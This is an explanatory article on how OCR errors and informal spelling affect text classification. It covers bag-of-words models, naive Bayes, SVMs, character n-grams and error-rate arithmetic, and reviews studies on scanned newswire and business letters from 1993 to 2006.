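# How OCR errors and informal spelling affect text classification

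## Text classification and the kinds of noise

Text classification is the task of assigning documents to predefined categories. Older papers call it text categorization. Newspapers use it to file advertisements under headings such as Cars for Sale, news agencies use it to route stories to subscribers, and mail programs use it to keep junk out of the inbox. Developers build most classifiers from clean, edited text and then run them on scanned letters, text messages or transcripts of phone calls, where many words differ from the form the writer intended or a dictionary would give. Researchers call these differences noise. How much noise harms a classifier depends on how the classifier uses words.

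### From documents to word counts

Until the late 1980s, engineers mostly wrote classification rules by hand. Sebastiani's 2001 survey, *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, reprints a rule that files a story under Wheat if it contains "wheat" and "farm", "wheat" and "tonnes", "bushels" and "export", or one of a few other pairs. In the 1990s researchers turned to machine learning. People label a set of documents, the training set, and an algorithm learns from it which words go with which category. Researchers then measure how well the classifier does on a second set of labelled documents, the test set, which is not used in training.

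The algorithm needs numerical input, usually a bag of words, which lists how often each word occurs in the document and ignores word order. "Wheat prices fell as wheat exports slowed" becomes wheat 2, prices 1, fell 1, and so on. Most systems delete function words such as "as" and "the", and many reduce the remaining words to stems, so that "connecting" and "connected" count as one term. A common refinement, tf-idf, multiplies each count by log(N/n), where N is the number of training documents and n is the number that contain the word. This gives little weight to words that occur in nearly every document.

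The system builds its vocabulary from the training documents and drops any word that occurs in none of them. So if a scanner's software turns "wheat" into "wbeat", and no training document contains "wbeat", the word contributes nothing to the classification. If "wbeat" did occur in training, it gets its own weight like any other word.

Naive Bayes is the easiest method to follow by hand. Training consists of estimating how often each word turns up inside a category and outside it. The classifier then combines those probabilities as if words occurred independently of one another, which they plainly do not (a story with "bushels" in it is more likely to mention wheat). The assumption is convenient because, after taking logarithms, the evidence simply adds up. In the version that records only whether a word is present, a word found in a share p of the category's documents and a share q of all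 the others adds

log [ p(1 − q) / q(1 − p) ]

to the document's score. The score starts from a value that reflects how rare the category is and how much the absence of its typical words counts against it, and the document goes into the category if the total ends up above zero.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 percent of stories belong under Wheat and that only three words matter. "Wheat" appears in 60 percent of wheat stories and 1 percent of the rest, "grain" in 50 and 2 percent, and "tonnes" in 40 and 4 percent. In natural logarithms, the three words add 5.0, 3.9 and 2.8 points. A story with none of them scores −5.9, and a story with all three scores +5.7. Losing any one word leaves that story's score above zero, so noise has to corrupt at least two of the three words to change the classifier's decision.

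A support vector machine (SVM) learns word weights differently. Each document is a point in a space with one dimension per vocabulary word, and training finds the boundary that separates the category's members from all other documents with the widest possible margin. Only the training documents closest to the boundary, the support vectors, determine its position. Linear SVMs, which are common in this field, have a flat boundary, so they also classify a document by adding up one weight per word.

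Vocabularies run to tens of thousands of words, and many systems shrink them first. This is feature selection: keep the words that best separate the categories and discard the rest. One popular ranking uses information gain, which measures how much knowing whether a word is present reduces uncertainty about the category. For a word t and a category c it is the sum of

P(t, c) · log [ P(t, c) / (P(t) P(c)) ]

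over the four combinations of word present or absent and document inside or outside the category. A word equally common inside and outside scores zero. Many researchers also delete every word that occurs in fewer than two to four training documents. Where the training text is itself noisy, that cruder filter should clear out most one-off garbled strings as well.

A classifier's features can be character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters, as well as whole words. The word "wheat" contains the 3-grams "whe", "hea" and "eat". If OCR misreads it as "wbeat", the result still contains "eat", so a classifier built on n-grams keeps part of the evidence that a classifier built on words loses. Language models use subword tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary, so they split a misspelt word into pieces instead of dropping it.

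### Scoring a classifier, and the Reuters collection

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is often a poor measure. If 1 percent of stories are about wheat, a program that never assigns that category is 99 percent accurate. Researchers who study rare categories therefore report precision, the share of documents placed in a category that belong there, and recall, the share of documents belonging there that the classifier found. Lowering the score a document needs to be placed in a category raises recall but usually lowers precision. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), and the breakeven point is the value at which precision and recall are equal. Microaveraging pools the decisions for all categories, so large categories dominate, while macroaveraging gives every category the same weight. Noise that ruins the results for a few rare categories can therefore barely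 change a microaverage.

Most of the classic studies use Reuters-21578, a collection of 21,578 stories from the 1987 Reuters newswire. Staff of Reuters and the Carnegie Group, a software company, assembled and labelled the stories that year, according to the collection's page at the UCI Machine Learning Repository. The labels include 135 topics, mostly in business and economics. According to Debole and Sebastiani's *An Analysis of the Relative Hardness of Reuters-21578 Subsets*, only 12,902 of the stories are usable, and nearly everyone uses the same split of 9,603 for training and 3,299 for testing. A story may have several topics or none. Some topics have thousands of stories and others a handful, and experimenters use the 10 largest topics, the 90 with at least one training and one test story, or the 115 with at least one training story. The ten-topic version is clearly the easiest, so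 scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

Newswire stories are edited before publication, so they contain few errors. *Statistical Learning for OCR Text Correction* (Mei, Islam and colleagues, 2016) cites counts from 1984 and 1991 that put errors at 0.05 to 0.2 percent of words in such text. Researchers who want noisy Reuters stories therefore have to create them, which takes some work but leaves them the clean originals for comparison.

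### Where the errors come from

*Special issue on noisy text analytics* (Knoblock, Lopresti and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes the errors of recognition software from the irregularities of informal writing. Both count as noise, but they affect a bag of words differently.

Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns an image of text into characters. Errors can arise because the paper or scan is poor, or because the software divides the page into the wrong columns, cuts broken or touching letters in the wrong place, or matches a cleanly cut shape to the wrong letter. According to Mei and colleagues, typical confusions include reading "ri" as "n" and "m" as "iii". In the 1907 bird book they used as test material, "yellowish" came out as "j^ellowish", and only about a quarter of the damaged words were one character edit away from the original. A missed space merges two words, and a stray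 one splits a word. Misread columns scramble sentences, but this hardly affects a bag-of-words representation, which ignores word order.

Classic OCR errors usually produce strings that are not words. Vinciarelli, in *Noisy Text Categorization* (2005), observes that most words with a misread character therefore "simply disappear" when the system builds its word counts. Newer vision-language models, which write out the text of a page image much as a chatbot writes an answer, rely heavily on their knowledge of the language. Nguyen and Zang, in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026), found that a wrong letter from a general vision-language model forms a real word far more often than chance would predict, while a wrong letter from a classical OCR system does so at a rate near chance.

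Speech recognisers have always made errors that are themselves real words, as have handwriting recognisers of the same design, because they output the sequence of words from a fixed list that best fits the signal. "Wheat" might come out as "heat", and a surname missing from the list cannot come out right. Each such error removes a correct word from the document and adds a false one, which may be evidence for another category. Speech recognisers also drop and insert whole words.

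People typing add, omit, replace and swap letters. Mei and colleagues cite an old count in which roughly 80 percent of human misspellings were one such edit away from the intended word. Swapped letters are common in typing but rare in OCR text. Most human errors produce non-words, as OCR errors do, but human errors are far less frequent. The same paper gives error rates from the 1980s of 1.5 to 2.5 percent of words for people writing by hand, compared with 7 to 16 percent for the OCR engines of the early 1990s.

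Informal spelling is mostly deliberate. *Unsupervised learning of multilingual short message service (SMS) dialect from noisy examples* (2008) lists abbreviations, dropped letters, phonetic spellings and improvised transliteration among the kinds of noise in text messages. Someone who types "2moro" means to, and it counts as noise only because it differs from standard spelling. Informal spelling is also regular, because it is habitual. "U" for "you" is so common that a classifier trained on text messages learns a usable weight for "u", whereas one trained on newswire has probably never seen it. Missing punctuation and erratic capitals are also typical of this kind of writing, but they make little difference to systems that strip punctuation and lower-case everything.

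### From character errors to word errors

The standard measure of noise is the character error rate (CER). It is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the correct text into the received text, divided by the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate (WER) is the same ratio counted in words. If OCR software reads "corn prices fell", which has 16 characters including spaces, as "com prices fell", the CER is 2/16, or 12.5 percent, because turning "rn" into "m" takes one substitution and one deletion. One of the three words is wrong, so the WER is 33 percent. If the software instead inserts a space and produces "corn pri ces fell", the CER is only 1/16, but the WER is 67 percent, because one word is wrong and there is an extra word.

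Output full of stray characters can push either rate above 100 percent. OCR-D (2022), the specification of a German project on OCR for historical prints, avoids this by dividing the number of edits by the sum of edits and correctly read characters. Neither rate reflects which word contains the error. Nguyen and Zang compare two errors that each count as one character edit. Readers easily correct "strategicallv" to "strategically", but they cannot tell from the line alone that "ACFD" should be the agency name "AGFD".

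A small CER becomes a large WER because a single wrong character spoils a whole word. CER is roughly the probability that a given character is wrong. If errors strike independently, a word of n characters survives intact with probability (1 − CER)^n:

| CER | 3 letters | 5 letters | 8 letters | 12 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 92% | 89% |
| 2% | 94% | 90% | 85% | 78% |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 66% | 54% |
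| 10% | 73% | 59% | 43% | 28% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 17% | 7% |

At 5 percent CER, a page looks 95 percent correct, but about a third of its eight-letter words contain an error. Short words are damaged less often, but they are disproportionately words like "the" and "of" that classifiers delete anyway. The words that carry the topic tend to be longer, so they are damaged more often.

Treating character errors as independent is an approximation, because a smudge or a fold damages neighbouring letters together. *Bounding the Probability of Error for High Precision Recognition* (2009) acknowledges this complication but makes the same assumption. When errors cluster, the same number of wrong characters falls on fewer words, so more words are left intact than the table predicts. This fits the experience of Rechtsprechung im Ostseeraum (2019), an archive project at Greifswald that transcribes old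 court records by machine and reports that WER is usually three to four times CER. At a CER of 5 percent, that would mean 15 to 20 percent of words are wrong, where the formula gives 23 percent for five-letter words.

Repetition makes a word more likely to survive. An eight-letter word that occurs once has a 66 percent chance of surviving 5 percent CER, but if it occurs three times, the chance that at least one copy survives is about 96 percent. The invented wheat classifier needs two of its three words. If a story contains "wheat", "grain" and "tonnes" once each, at least two survive about 86 percent of the time. If it contains each of them twice, the figure is 99 percent. These calculations suggest that long documents with a repetitive vocabulary will withstand OCR errors much better than one-line messages, provided the errors are random and produce non-words.

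### Wrong labels and hostile spelling

Label noise, which is easy to confuse with text noise, means wrong or inconsistent category labels on text that may itself have no errors. Debole and Sebastiani report, for example, that 8,676 stories in Reuters-21578 are unusable because there is ample evidence that the people assigning topics never considered them. An experiment that treats those stories as belonging to no topic will count a classifier as wrong when it correctly identifies one as being about wheat. Some inconsistency is unavoidable, since two trained indexers may disagree over whether a report on Clinton at Dizzy Gillespie's funeral belongs under Politics or Jazz. Label noise limits the score a classifier can reach even on clean text, and correcting the spelling does not reduce it.

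The survival arithmetic also assumes that errors occur regardless of how much a word matters to the classifier. A spammer who knows or guesses which words a filter weighs most heavily will misspell those. In the wheat example, random errors at 5 percent CER make the classifier miss a story with one copy of each word about one time in seven. Someone who deliberately misspells "wheat" and "grain" makes it miss the story every time by changing two letters. A low average loss under random errors is therefore compatible with a very high loss when a writer is trying to get past the classifier.

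## 1993–1998: the first classifiers for scanned documents

By the early 1990s offices and archives were scanning paper in bulk, and correcting the OCR text was expensive. Cavnar and Gillies (1994), in *Data Retrieval and the Realities of Document Conversion*, put the errors at ten to twenty a page even under ideal conditions, and at many more on faded or discoloured originals. Some companies skipped the correction, indexed the raw OCR text for searching, and showed the user an image of the page. This was safe only if the errors did little harm to search. Anyone who wanted a computer to sort incoming letters also needed to know how much the errors hurt classification, but researchers studied search first.

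### Search on uncorrected text

Taghva, Borsack and colleagues (1994), in *The Effects of Noisy Data on Text Retrieval*, ran the same queries on a database of scanned scientific documents and on a version corrected to 99.8 percent accuracy. The errors had an insignificant effect. Croft, Harding and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Information Retrieval Accuracy with Simulated OCR Output*, thought this test was too narrow. The database was small, and nobody had judged which documents were relevant to each query, so the comparison only measured how much the two sets of results overlapped.

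Building a test collection from scanned paper would have been expensive, so Croft and colleagues simulated OCR errors in four existing collections. Researchers at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, had measured how often various OCR products misread words on 460 pages, by page quality and word length. Croft and colleagues randomly assigned each page of text to one of five quality groups and deleted words at the rate measured for that group and word length. They did this for the best and worst products. The worst read about 99 percent of words correctly on the cleanest pages and 62 percent on the dirtiest. Croft and colleagues scored the results by average precision, which is precision averaged over ten levels of recall.

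| Collection | Characters per document | Index words lost, worst / best product | Relative fall in average precision, worst / best product |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPL (short documents) | 327 | 17% / 4% | 10.1% / 9.1% |
| CACM (computer science abstracts) | 512 | 16% / 4% | 6.9% / 1.7% |
| Wall Street Journal articles | 2,828 | 15% / 4% | 4.5% / 1.5% |
| WEST (court cases) | 24,889 | 15% / 4% | 4.0% / 0.4% |

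All four collections lost about the same share of their words, but results fell most for the short documents, presumably because a long court case repeats its important words. Queries also ranged from about 7 words for NPL to 33 for the Wall Street Journal, and a long query has more chances of a match. The individual figures are rough. When Croft and colleagues repeated the CACM experiment with new random errors, the worst product's results ranged from an 11.7 percent loss to a 1.4 percent gain. The simulation also understated the errors OCR makes, because it deleted words but never turned one into another, and it left out the garbage that OCR software produces when it tries to read a map or a drawing as text.

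Averages can also hide large losses. In one CACM run with the worst product, precision was 3 percent lower when the search had found a tenth of the relevant documents and 34 percent lower when it had found all of them. A document that contains many of the query words can lose one and stay near the top, while a document that contained only one or two may drop far down the ranking. Taghva, Borsack and Condit (1994) likewise found that OCR errors could greatly affect individual queries. *Effects of OCR Errors on Ranking and Feedback* (1996) describes a case in which average precision and recall held steady although the ranking of the relevant documents changed. Much of the change came from cosine normalisation, which divides a document's word weights by their combined size so that long documents do not rank higher just because of their length. Garbled strings get high weights because they are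 rare, so they can increase the divisor and lower the score of every correct word.

Vinciarelli later argued that success in searching OCR text does not prove that classifiers will work well on it. A search program looks only for the few words in the query, so errors elsewhere in the document hardly matter. An important word also usually occurs more than once, and the query words are unlikely to all be misread. An SVM, however, uses the whole document, and Vinciarelli cites evidence that SVMs do worse when their input contains many irrelevant features, such as misread words. This concern applies mainly to classifiers trained on OCR text, whose vocabularies may include thousands of strings like "wbeat".

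Search users are also often satisfied with the top results, where the losses were smallest, but a program that sorts mail has to file every letter, including those that have lost most of the words that indicate their category.

### INFOCLAS and the business letters

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in Kaiserslautern built INFOCLAS, a program that assigned German business letters to one of five types: order, offer, inquiry, enclosure or advertisement. An office could then route the letters automatically and use other software to search each one for the details relevant to its type.

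Hoch describes INFOCLAS in *Using IR Techniques for Text Classification in Document Analysis*. The program reduced each word to its stem, kept the nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and unknown words, and gave more weight to words that occurred in few letters. It then compared these words with three word lists for each type of letter. Primary words were highly typical of the type, while several types could share secondary and tertiary words. Each match added to the type's score the word's weight multiplied by a constant, which was largest for primary words. To draw up the lists, staff ranked the words of 83 letters by frequency and edited the ranking by hand. They had removed the OCR errors from these letters, so the lists came from clean text, but INFOCLAS classified noisy text. Noise that is present in the test text but not in the training text is called mismatched.

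Hoch tested INFOCLAS on the uncorrected OCR output of 42 letters, in which about 80 percent of words were right. It ranked the correct type first for 24 letters (57 percent) and second for 8, and failed on 10. Vinciarelli later quoted the 57 percent next to a word error rate of 20 percent, but these two figures alone don't show that OCR errors caused the misclassifications.

Hoch's breakdown by type makes that doubtful. Seven of the 42 letters belonged to none of the five types, and six of the ten failures came from those seven. Without them, INFOCLAS was right on 23 of 35 letters, or 66 percent. Another three letters were so short that they left only 3, 6 and 9 words to match. OCR certainly caused some of the trouble, and the software could not read one letter from a dot-matrix printer at all, but Hoch does not count how many failures were due to OCR. He also did not run the program on correct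 versions of the 42 letters, so nobody can separate the effect of the OCR errors from the difficulty of the task.

An earlier report on INFOCLAS, Hoch and Dengel's *Document Highlighting*, does not fill the gap. The program classified 51 of 61 letters correctly on the set that had supplied its word lists, and 9 of 12 new letters that their own system had read. Hoch and Dengel were surprised that the results hardly got worse. But a program should do well on the letters behind its word lists, and 12 test letters are too few to distinguish a difference of one or two from chance.

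The categories themselves may have been a harder problem than the OCR errors. Hoch's word list for offers includes the stems for "offer", "order", "delivery" and "invoice". Hoch and Dengel's report gives the identical list for orders. One of the captions is presumably wrong, but a list that could plausibly belong to either type will not separate the two very well, even in letters without OCR errors.

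### Cavnar and Trenkle's n-grams

INFOCLAS matched whole words. In *N-Gram-Based Text Categorization* (1994), Cavnar and Trenkle proposed comparing character n-grams instead. Their institute in Michigan had developed the technique to read postal addresses from very poor images.

Their program pads each word with blanks to mark where it begins and ends, then cuts it into all runs of one to five characters, called n-grams. With "_" for a blank, the 2-grams of "wheat" are _w, wh, he, ea, at and t_. The program counts every n-gram in a text, sorts them by frequency, and keeps only the ranked list, which is the text's profile. It builds a profile for each category from sample text and one for each new document.

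To compare two profiles, the program counts how many places each n-gram in the document's profile is from its position in the category's profile. An n-gram that is second in the document and fifth in the category is 3 places out. An n-gram missing from the category's profile gets a fixed maximum value. The sum of these values is the "out-of-place" distance, and the program assigns the document to the category with the smallest distance.

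In a toy example, a category's profile is just the six 2-grams of "wheat", in the order ea, at, he, wh, t_, _w, and each n-gram in a document that is missing from this profile adds 6 to the distance. A document with the same profile is at distance 0. If OCR software misreads "wheat" as "wbeat", the document has "be" and "wb" instead of "he" and "wh". Those two add 6 each, and the other four keep their positions and add nothing, so the distance is 12. A document containing only "maize" shares no 2-grams with the category, so its distance is 36.

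Longer n-grams are more fragile, because more of them include the wrong letter:

| Length of n-gram | Number in "wheat" | Number also in "wbeat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| All | 29 | 17 |

Some of the 17 are of little use, such as a "t" followed by blanks, which every word ending in "t" has. An error in the middle of the word does slightly more damage, leaving 15 in "whcat". In an example from Cavnar and Gillies, "RETRIEVAL" is misread as "RETBIEUAL", with two wrong letters, and keeps 6 of its 10 2-grams. "RETRIEVAL" shares 7 with "RETRIEVING", so two OCR errors change about as many 2-grams as a different ending does. N-grams can therefore also partly replace a stemmer, without any knowledge of the language.

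A single error matters even less in a document of normal length. Misreading one "wheat" as "wbeat" lowers the counts of "wh" and "he" by one, which may move them a place or two down the ranking. The false "wb" occurs once and ranks near the bottom, where a limit of a few hundred n-grams per profile will usually exclude it.

Cavnar and Trenkle first used the method to recognise languages, on 3,478 articles in eight languages from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The sample text for each language was 20,000 to 120,000 bytes long. With profiles of 400 n-grams, they reported correctly identifying the language of 99.8 percent of the articles. They mention 7 errors, but their breakdown lists 11, which makes the figure 99.7 percent. Accuracy was still 98.3 percent on articles of up to 300 bytes, a few lines of text.

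Sorting by subject was less accurate. They took 778 articles from five newsgroups on computing and compared them with profiles made from lists of frequently asked questions. The program matched 80 percent of the articles on compilers to the right list, 77 percent of those on security and 78 percent of those on data compression, but only 30 percent of those on artificial intelligence. The overall rate for these four groups was 65 percent. The fifth group, on graphics, had no list of its own.

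The method was probably less accurate for subjects than for languages because subject-specific n-grams rank lower. Cavnar and Trenkle observed that the top 300 or so n-grams mostly reflect the language, and that n-grams typical of a subject only begin to appear below that. Those n-grams are rarer, so a few errors or a short text can easily reorder them. The method had its lasting success with languages, and *TextCat*, a later program that uses it, recognises 69.

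Cavnar and Trenkle call their method ideally suited to noisy text from email or OCR, and the arithmetic above gives a good reason to expect that. But they did not test it on OCR text or compare clean and noisy versions of the same articles. They hoped to compare n-grams with whole words next. Researchers later tried n-grams on text messages.

### Classifying by the shape of words

Ittner, Lewis and Ahn (1995) studied how to classify poorly scanned documents in *Text categorization of low quality images*. A year later, Nakayama's *Content-Oriented Categorization of Document Images* listed their work among several studies that had found OCR output satisfactory for retrieval. Nakayama complained that OCR was slow and wanted to see how well a classifier could work without it.

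His program sorted letters by outline into a few classes instead of identifying each one. Capitals, digits and tall letters such as "h", "b" and "t" became A, letters with tails such as "g" and "p" became g, "c" and "e" became e, and most other small letters became x. "Wheat" became xAexA. Because "h" and "b" were in the same class, misreading the word as "wbeat" did not change its shape. "Steak" and "steal" also became xAexA, so the program could not tell the three words apart. In a lexicon of 122,545 words, however, each shape stood for only 1.38 words on average, and among nouns 88 percent of the shapes stood for a single word.

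Nakayama collected 500 newswire articles, 50 on each of ten topics chosen to be easy to tell apart, including golf, recipes, the stock market and the Tokyo subway attack. He printed the articles, photocopied them repeatedly, and scanned the first, third and fifth generations. He used 30 articles per topic for training and 20 for testing, and ran the same kind of classifier on OCR text and on word shapes.

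| Photocopy generation | Words read correctly by OCR | Articles classified correctly, OCR text | Articles classified correctly, word shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96.3% | 98% | 97% |
| Third | 92.8% | 98% | 96% |
| Fifth | 80.7% | 95% | 77% |

With OCR text, the classifier got 196 of 200 articles right on the first generation and 189 on the fifth. Nakayama did not classify the original electronic articles, so these results compare a good scan with a bad one. Because accuracy on the originals could not have exceeded 100 percent, OCR errors on the fifth generation lowered accuracy by at most 5.5 percentage points.

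Nearly all of the loss in accuracy was in short articles. Between the first and fifth generations, accuracy fell from 98 to 86 percent for articles under 400 words but stayed at 97 percent for those over 800 words. This would be expected, since longer articles repeat more words, and a repeated word is more likely to be recognized correctly at least once.

The OCR software got about 80 percent of the words right in both experiments, but Nakayama's classifier was correct 95 percent of the time and Hoch's INFOCLAS 57 percent. Nakayama's newswire articles averaged 647 words, while Hoch's letters had 100 to 200. Nakayama had also chosen clearly distinct topics, and every article belonged to one of them, whereas some of Hoch's letters fit none of his categories. Word error rate alone is a poor guide to how well a classifier will do.

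Classification by word shape was accurate on good copies, but its accuracy fell sharply on poorer ones. Nakayama attributes this to the kind of error each method made. His OCR software usually turned an illegible word into a non-word, which the classifier ignored, so the article in effect became shorter. The shape program always produced some shape, and a wrong shape could match another word and count towards the wrong topic. In one of his samples, a drop of ink changed the shape of "many" from xxng to xxAg.

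The shape program was much faster, however. On the fifth-generation copies it took 28 minutes, while OCR took more than 24 hours. Some of its errors may also have come from the implementation rather than the method, since the program had no step for separating touching letters, which are common on bad photocopies. Spitz and Maghbouleh (1999), in *Text categorization using character shape codes*, found that shape codes from page images maintained or slightly improved topic identification, and they considered the codes especially useful on poor pages.

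### Testing on OCR text and correct text together

In his 2005 survey, Vinciarelli found only three earlier studies of classification on noisy text, and only one of them, a naive Bayes experiment by Taghva's group, had clean versions of the documents for comparison. He does not mention *Evaluation OCR and Non-OCR Text Representations for Learning Document Classifiers* (1997), for which Junker and Hoch also had clean versions. They classified German business letters and abstracts of technical reports, both as OCR text and as correct text, using seven ways of turning a text into features. Some of these used single words, with or without function words, or relied on an analysis of German word forms and compounds, and others used character n-grams.

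*An experimental evaluation of OCR text representations for learning document classifiers* (Junker and Hoch, 1998), the journal version, reports that n-grams could compete with features that needed linguistic analysis, on both OCR text and correct text. Tolerance of misread letters therefore cannot be the whole reason n-grams did well. Another reason is probably that German writes compounds as one word. "Lieferung" (delivery) and "Lieferbedingung" (terms of delivery) are unrelated entries in a bag of words, though they share the n-grams in "Liefer". INFOCLAS had trouble with these compounds because its stemming software could not split them. Compounds are also long, so they are more likely to contain an OCR error. At a character error rate of 5 percent, "Zahlungsbedingung" (terms of payment) is recognized without error only about 42 percent of the time.

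## 2001–2006: measuring the cost of OCR errors

By 2001 a Harvard project had put the price of having people type in a page at 10 to 13 times that of uncorrected OCR, according to Murata, Busagala and colleagues (2006) in *The Impact of OCR Accuracy and Feature Transformation on Automatic Text Classification*. For libraries, paying that much made sense only if OCR errors did real damage. To measure the damage to classification, researchers had to classify both the OCR text and the correct text of the same documents, as Junker and Hoch had done with German letters and abstracts.

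### Naive Bayes and the garbled vocabulary

In 2001, Taghva's group in Las Vegas, which had earlier found that OCR errors hardly affected search, tested their effect on a naive Bayes classifier. In their setting, the errors had no effect on classification. According to Vinciarelli, who ran experiments on lost and false words in 2005, the test used 400 documents with a word error rate of about 14 percent, covering six of 52 categories.

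At that error rate, a word that occurs twice in a document has a 98 percent chance of being read correctly at least once if errors are independent, so most documents should keep enough evidence to be classified. Still, "no effect" is a strong conclusion to draw from 400 documents, because a loss of one or two percentage points would be only four to eight documents and hard to distinguish from no loss. Six categories also require fewer fine distinctions than 52 would.

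The group also noticed that reducing the number of features removed many of the OCR errors and improved the results. This suggests that their training text also contained OCR errors, because a vocabulary drawn from clean text would have had none to remove.

Rare OCR errors drop out when a program selects words by information gain. Suppose 20 of 400 training documents belong to the category Wheat, and "wbeat" occurs in only one document, which is in that category. Its information gain, in natural logarithms, is 0.0075. A correct topic word that occurs in 12 of the 20 wheat documents and 4 of the other 380 has an information gain of 0.079, about ten times as much. If the program keeps only the best-scoring words, it will drop "wbeat", along with many correct but rare words.

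A garbled string passes this filter only if the OCR software makes the same mistake often, and mostly in documents of one category. Such a string is worth keeping because it is as good a sign of the category as the word it replaced.

Feature selection trims the vocabulary but doesn't correct the documents, so a story whose only "wheat" has become "wbeat" has still lost that word. In *Effects of OCR errors on text categorization*, a thesis that Taghva supervised, Mackovski (2001) tried to recover such words by replacing garbled strings with lexicon words a small edit distance away. The correction program also used a list of the words the classifier weighted most heavily, presumably because those are the ones worth recovering. Taghva's group also tried a thesaurus, so that a rule-based classifier working on OCR text could match related terms as well as its own, but neither of the two methods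 they tested improved the results significantly.

### Printing and rescanning the newswire

To show how the loss grows as the text gets worse, researchers need the same documents at many levels of damage. Zu, Murata and colleagues at Mie University in Japan produced such a set for their 2004 paper, *The Impact of OCR Accuracy on Automatic Text Classification*. They took 750 stories from Reuters-21578, 150 on each of five topics: corporate takeovers, crude oil, company earnings, grain and trade. They printed the stories in 11-point Times, scanned them at 300 dots per inch (dpi), and used Photoshop to reduce the images in steps down to 140 dpi. Then they ran commercial OCR software on every version. Croft and colleagues had simulated OCR errors by deleting words, but the Mie group's text contained real OCR errors, including merged words and stray punctuation. The group could also check the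 OCR output against the original stories.

They tried six classifiers, including SVMs. The simplest, Euclidean distance, averages the word counts of each category's training documents and puts a new document in the category with the nearest average. Another, modified projection distance, gives less weight to differences in the directions in which a category's training documents vary among themselves. Before classifying, they used principal component analysis to replace thousands of word counts with a much smaller number of combined features.

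A linear SVM classified 95.6 percent of the original stories correctly. Its accuracy was 95.2 percent when the OCR software read 83 percent of the words correctly, and 93.2 percent when the software read 63 percent correctly. The accuracy of classification by Euclidean distance fell from 83.6 to 66.0 percent over the same range. Zu and colleagues concluded that accuracy did not drop much until the software misread about one word in five.

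Two years later, Murata and colleagues repeated the experiment with scans down to 130 dpi. This time the losses were larger:

| Resolution (dpi) | Characters read correctly | Words read correctly | Linear SVM | Modified projection distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99.3% | 97.2% | 93.3% | 93.1% | 74.3% |
| 200 | 98.4% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.8% | 70.7% |
| 150 | 96.0% | 84.3% | 92.0% | 92.5% | 67.2% |
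| 145 | 89.8% | 72.1% | 89.9% | 91.6% | 62.1% |
| 140 | 82.8% | 63.7% | 87.5% | 89.3% | 58.4% |
| 135 | 71.6% | 53.8% | 84.9% | 86.3% | 51.9% |
| 130 | 57.7% | 41.0% | 76.1% | 78.1% | 44.9% |

The SVM's accuracy fell slowly at first, then faster as OCR errors accumulated. Between 300 and 150 dpi, the software's word recognition fell by 13 percentage points and the SVM's accuracy fell by 1.3. Between 135 and 130 dpi, word recognition fell by another 13 points and accuracy fell by 8.8. One would expect this pattern if the documents contained more words than the SVM needed to classify them, since the lost words would be mostly surplus at first.

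The OCR software fails abruptly below 150 dpi. In 11-point Times, a small letter such as "x" is about 20 pixels high at 300 dpi but only about 9 at 130 dpi, which leaves few pixels to distinguish an "e" from a "c".

Errors at the lowest resolutions also seem to have come in clusters. At 130 dpi the software misread 42 percent of characters. If those errors had been independent, it would have read only about 6 percent of five-letter words correctly, yet it read 41 percent of all words correctly. Some lines or whole stories must have been read fairly well while others became unreadable. The SVM's 76 percent accuracy may therefore be an average over stories that were still easy to classify and stories with almost no readable text.

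With about 63 percent of words correct, the linear SVM scored 93.2 percent in 2004 but 87.5 percent in 2006. Both papers describe the same procedure: divide the 750 stories into three sets of 250, test on each set after training on the other two, and average the results. But all except one of the 42 accuracy figures in the 2004 paper correspond to a whole number of stories out of 250, which would be very unlikely for averages over 750. The 2004 results therefore probably come from a single test set. If so, the SVM's whole loss that year, from 95.6 to 93.2 percent, was six stories. The 2006 figures do fit 750 stories and deserve more trust, but the difference between the two years still looks too large for chance alone. It may be partly because misread words in 2006 contained more wrong characters and the group had by then begun to drop rare words from the vocabulary.

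Neither paper makes clear whether the classifiers were trained on the original stories or on scanned ones, which affects how to interpret the results. Reuters writes "pct" for "percent", and in the sample story that both papers print, the software read "pct" as "pet" even at 300 dpi. A classifier trained on clean stories would ignore "pet" or treat it as evidence about animals, while one trained on scans would learn that it occurs in business news. If the training text was clean, the table shows the loss in performance when only the test text contains OCR errors, and training on scanned stories might have reduced that loss.

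### Why lost words shrink a document

Murata and colleagues blamed much of the damage on their classifiers' use of absolute word frequency, meaning plain counts, to represent text. When the OCR software misreads 60 percent of a story's words, the counts of the correct words fall by about 60 percent, so the story looks like a much shorter one. Plain counts therefore depend on a story's length and scan quality as well as its topic.

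An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that only three words matter, "wheat", "tonnes" and "profit". Grain stories contain them 10, 5 and 0 times on average, and earnings stories, which are brief, contain them 0, 0 and 2 times. If a bad scanner loses 60 percent of the words in a typical grain story, its counts fall to 4, 2 and 0.

| Version of the grain story | wheat, tonnes, profit | Distance to grain average | Distance to earnings average |
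|---|---|---|---|
| Original, plain counts | 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 11.4 |
| Scanned, plain counts | 4, 2, 0 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Scanned, relative frequencies | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

With plain counts, the classifier assigns the scanned story to earnings even though it doesn't contain the word "profit". OCR errors have moved the story's counts towards zero, and the average counts for earnings stories are also close to zero. The first step in correcting this is to divide each count by the total number of vocabulary words in the document, which gives relative word frequency. If every count has shrunk by the same factor, so has the total, and the scanned story has the same relative frequencies as the original.

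It matters which words are counted in the total, because garbled strings can inflate it, as they did the divisor in cosine normalisation. Murata and colleagues counted only the words in their vocabulary, which excluded the rarest ones, so most garbled strings should not have entered the total.

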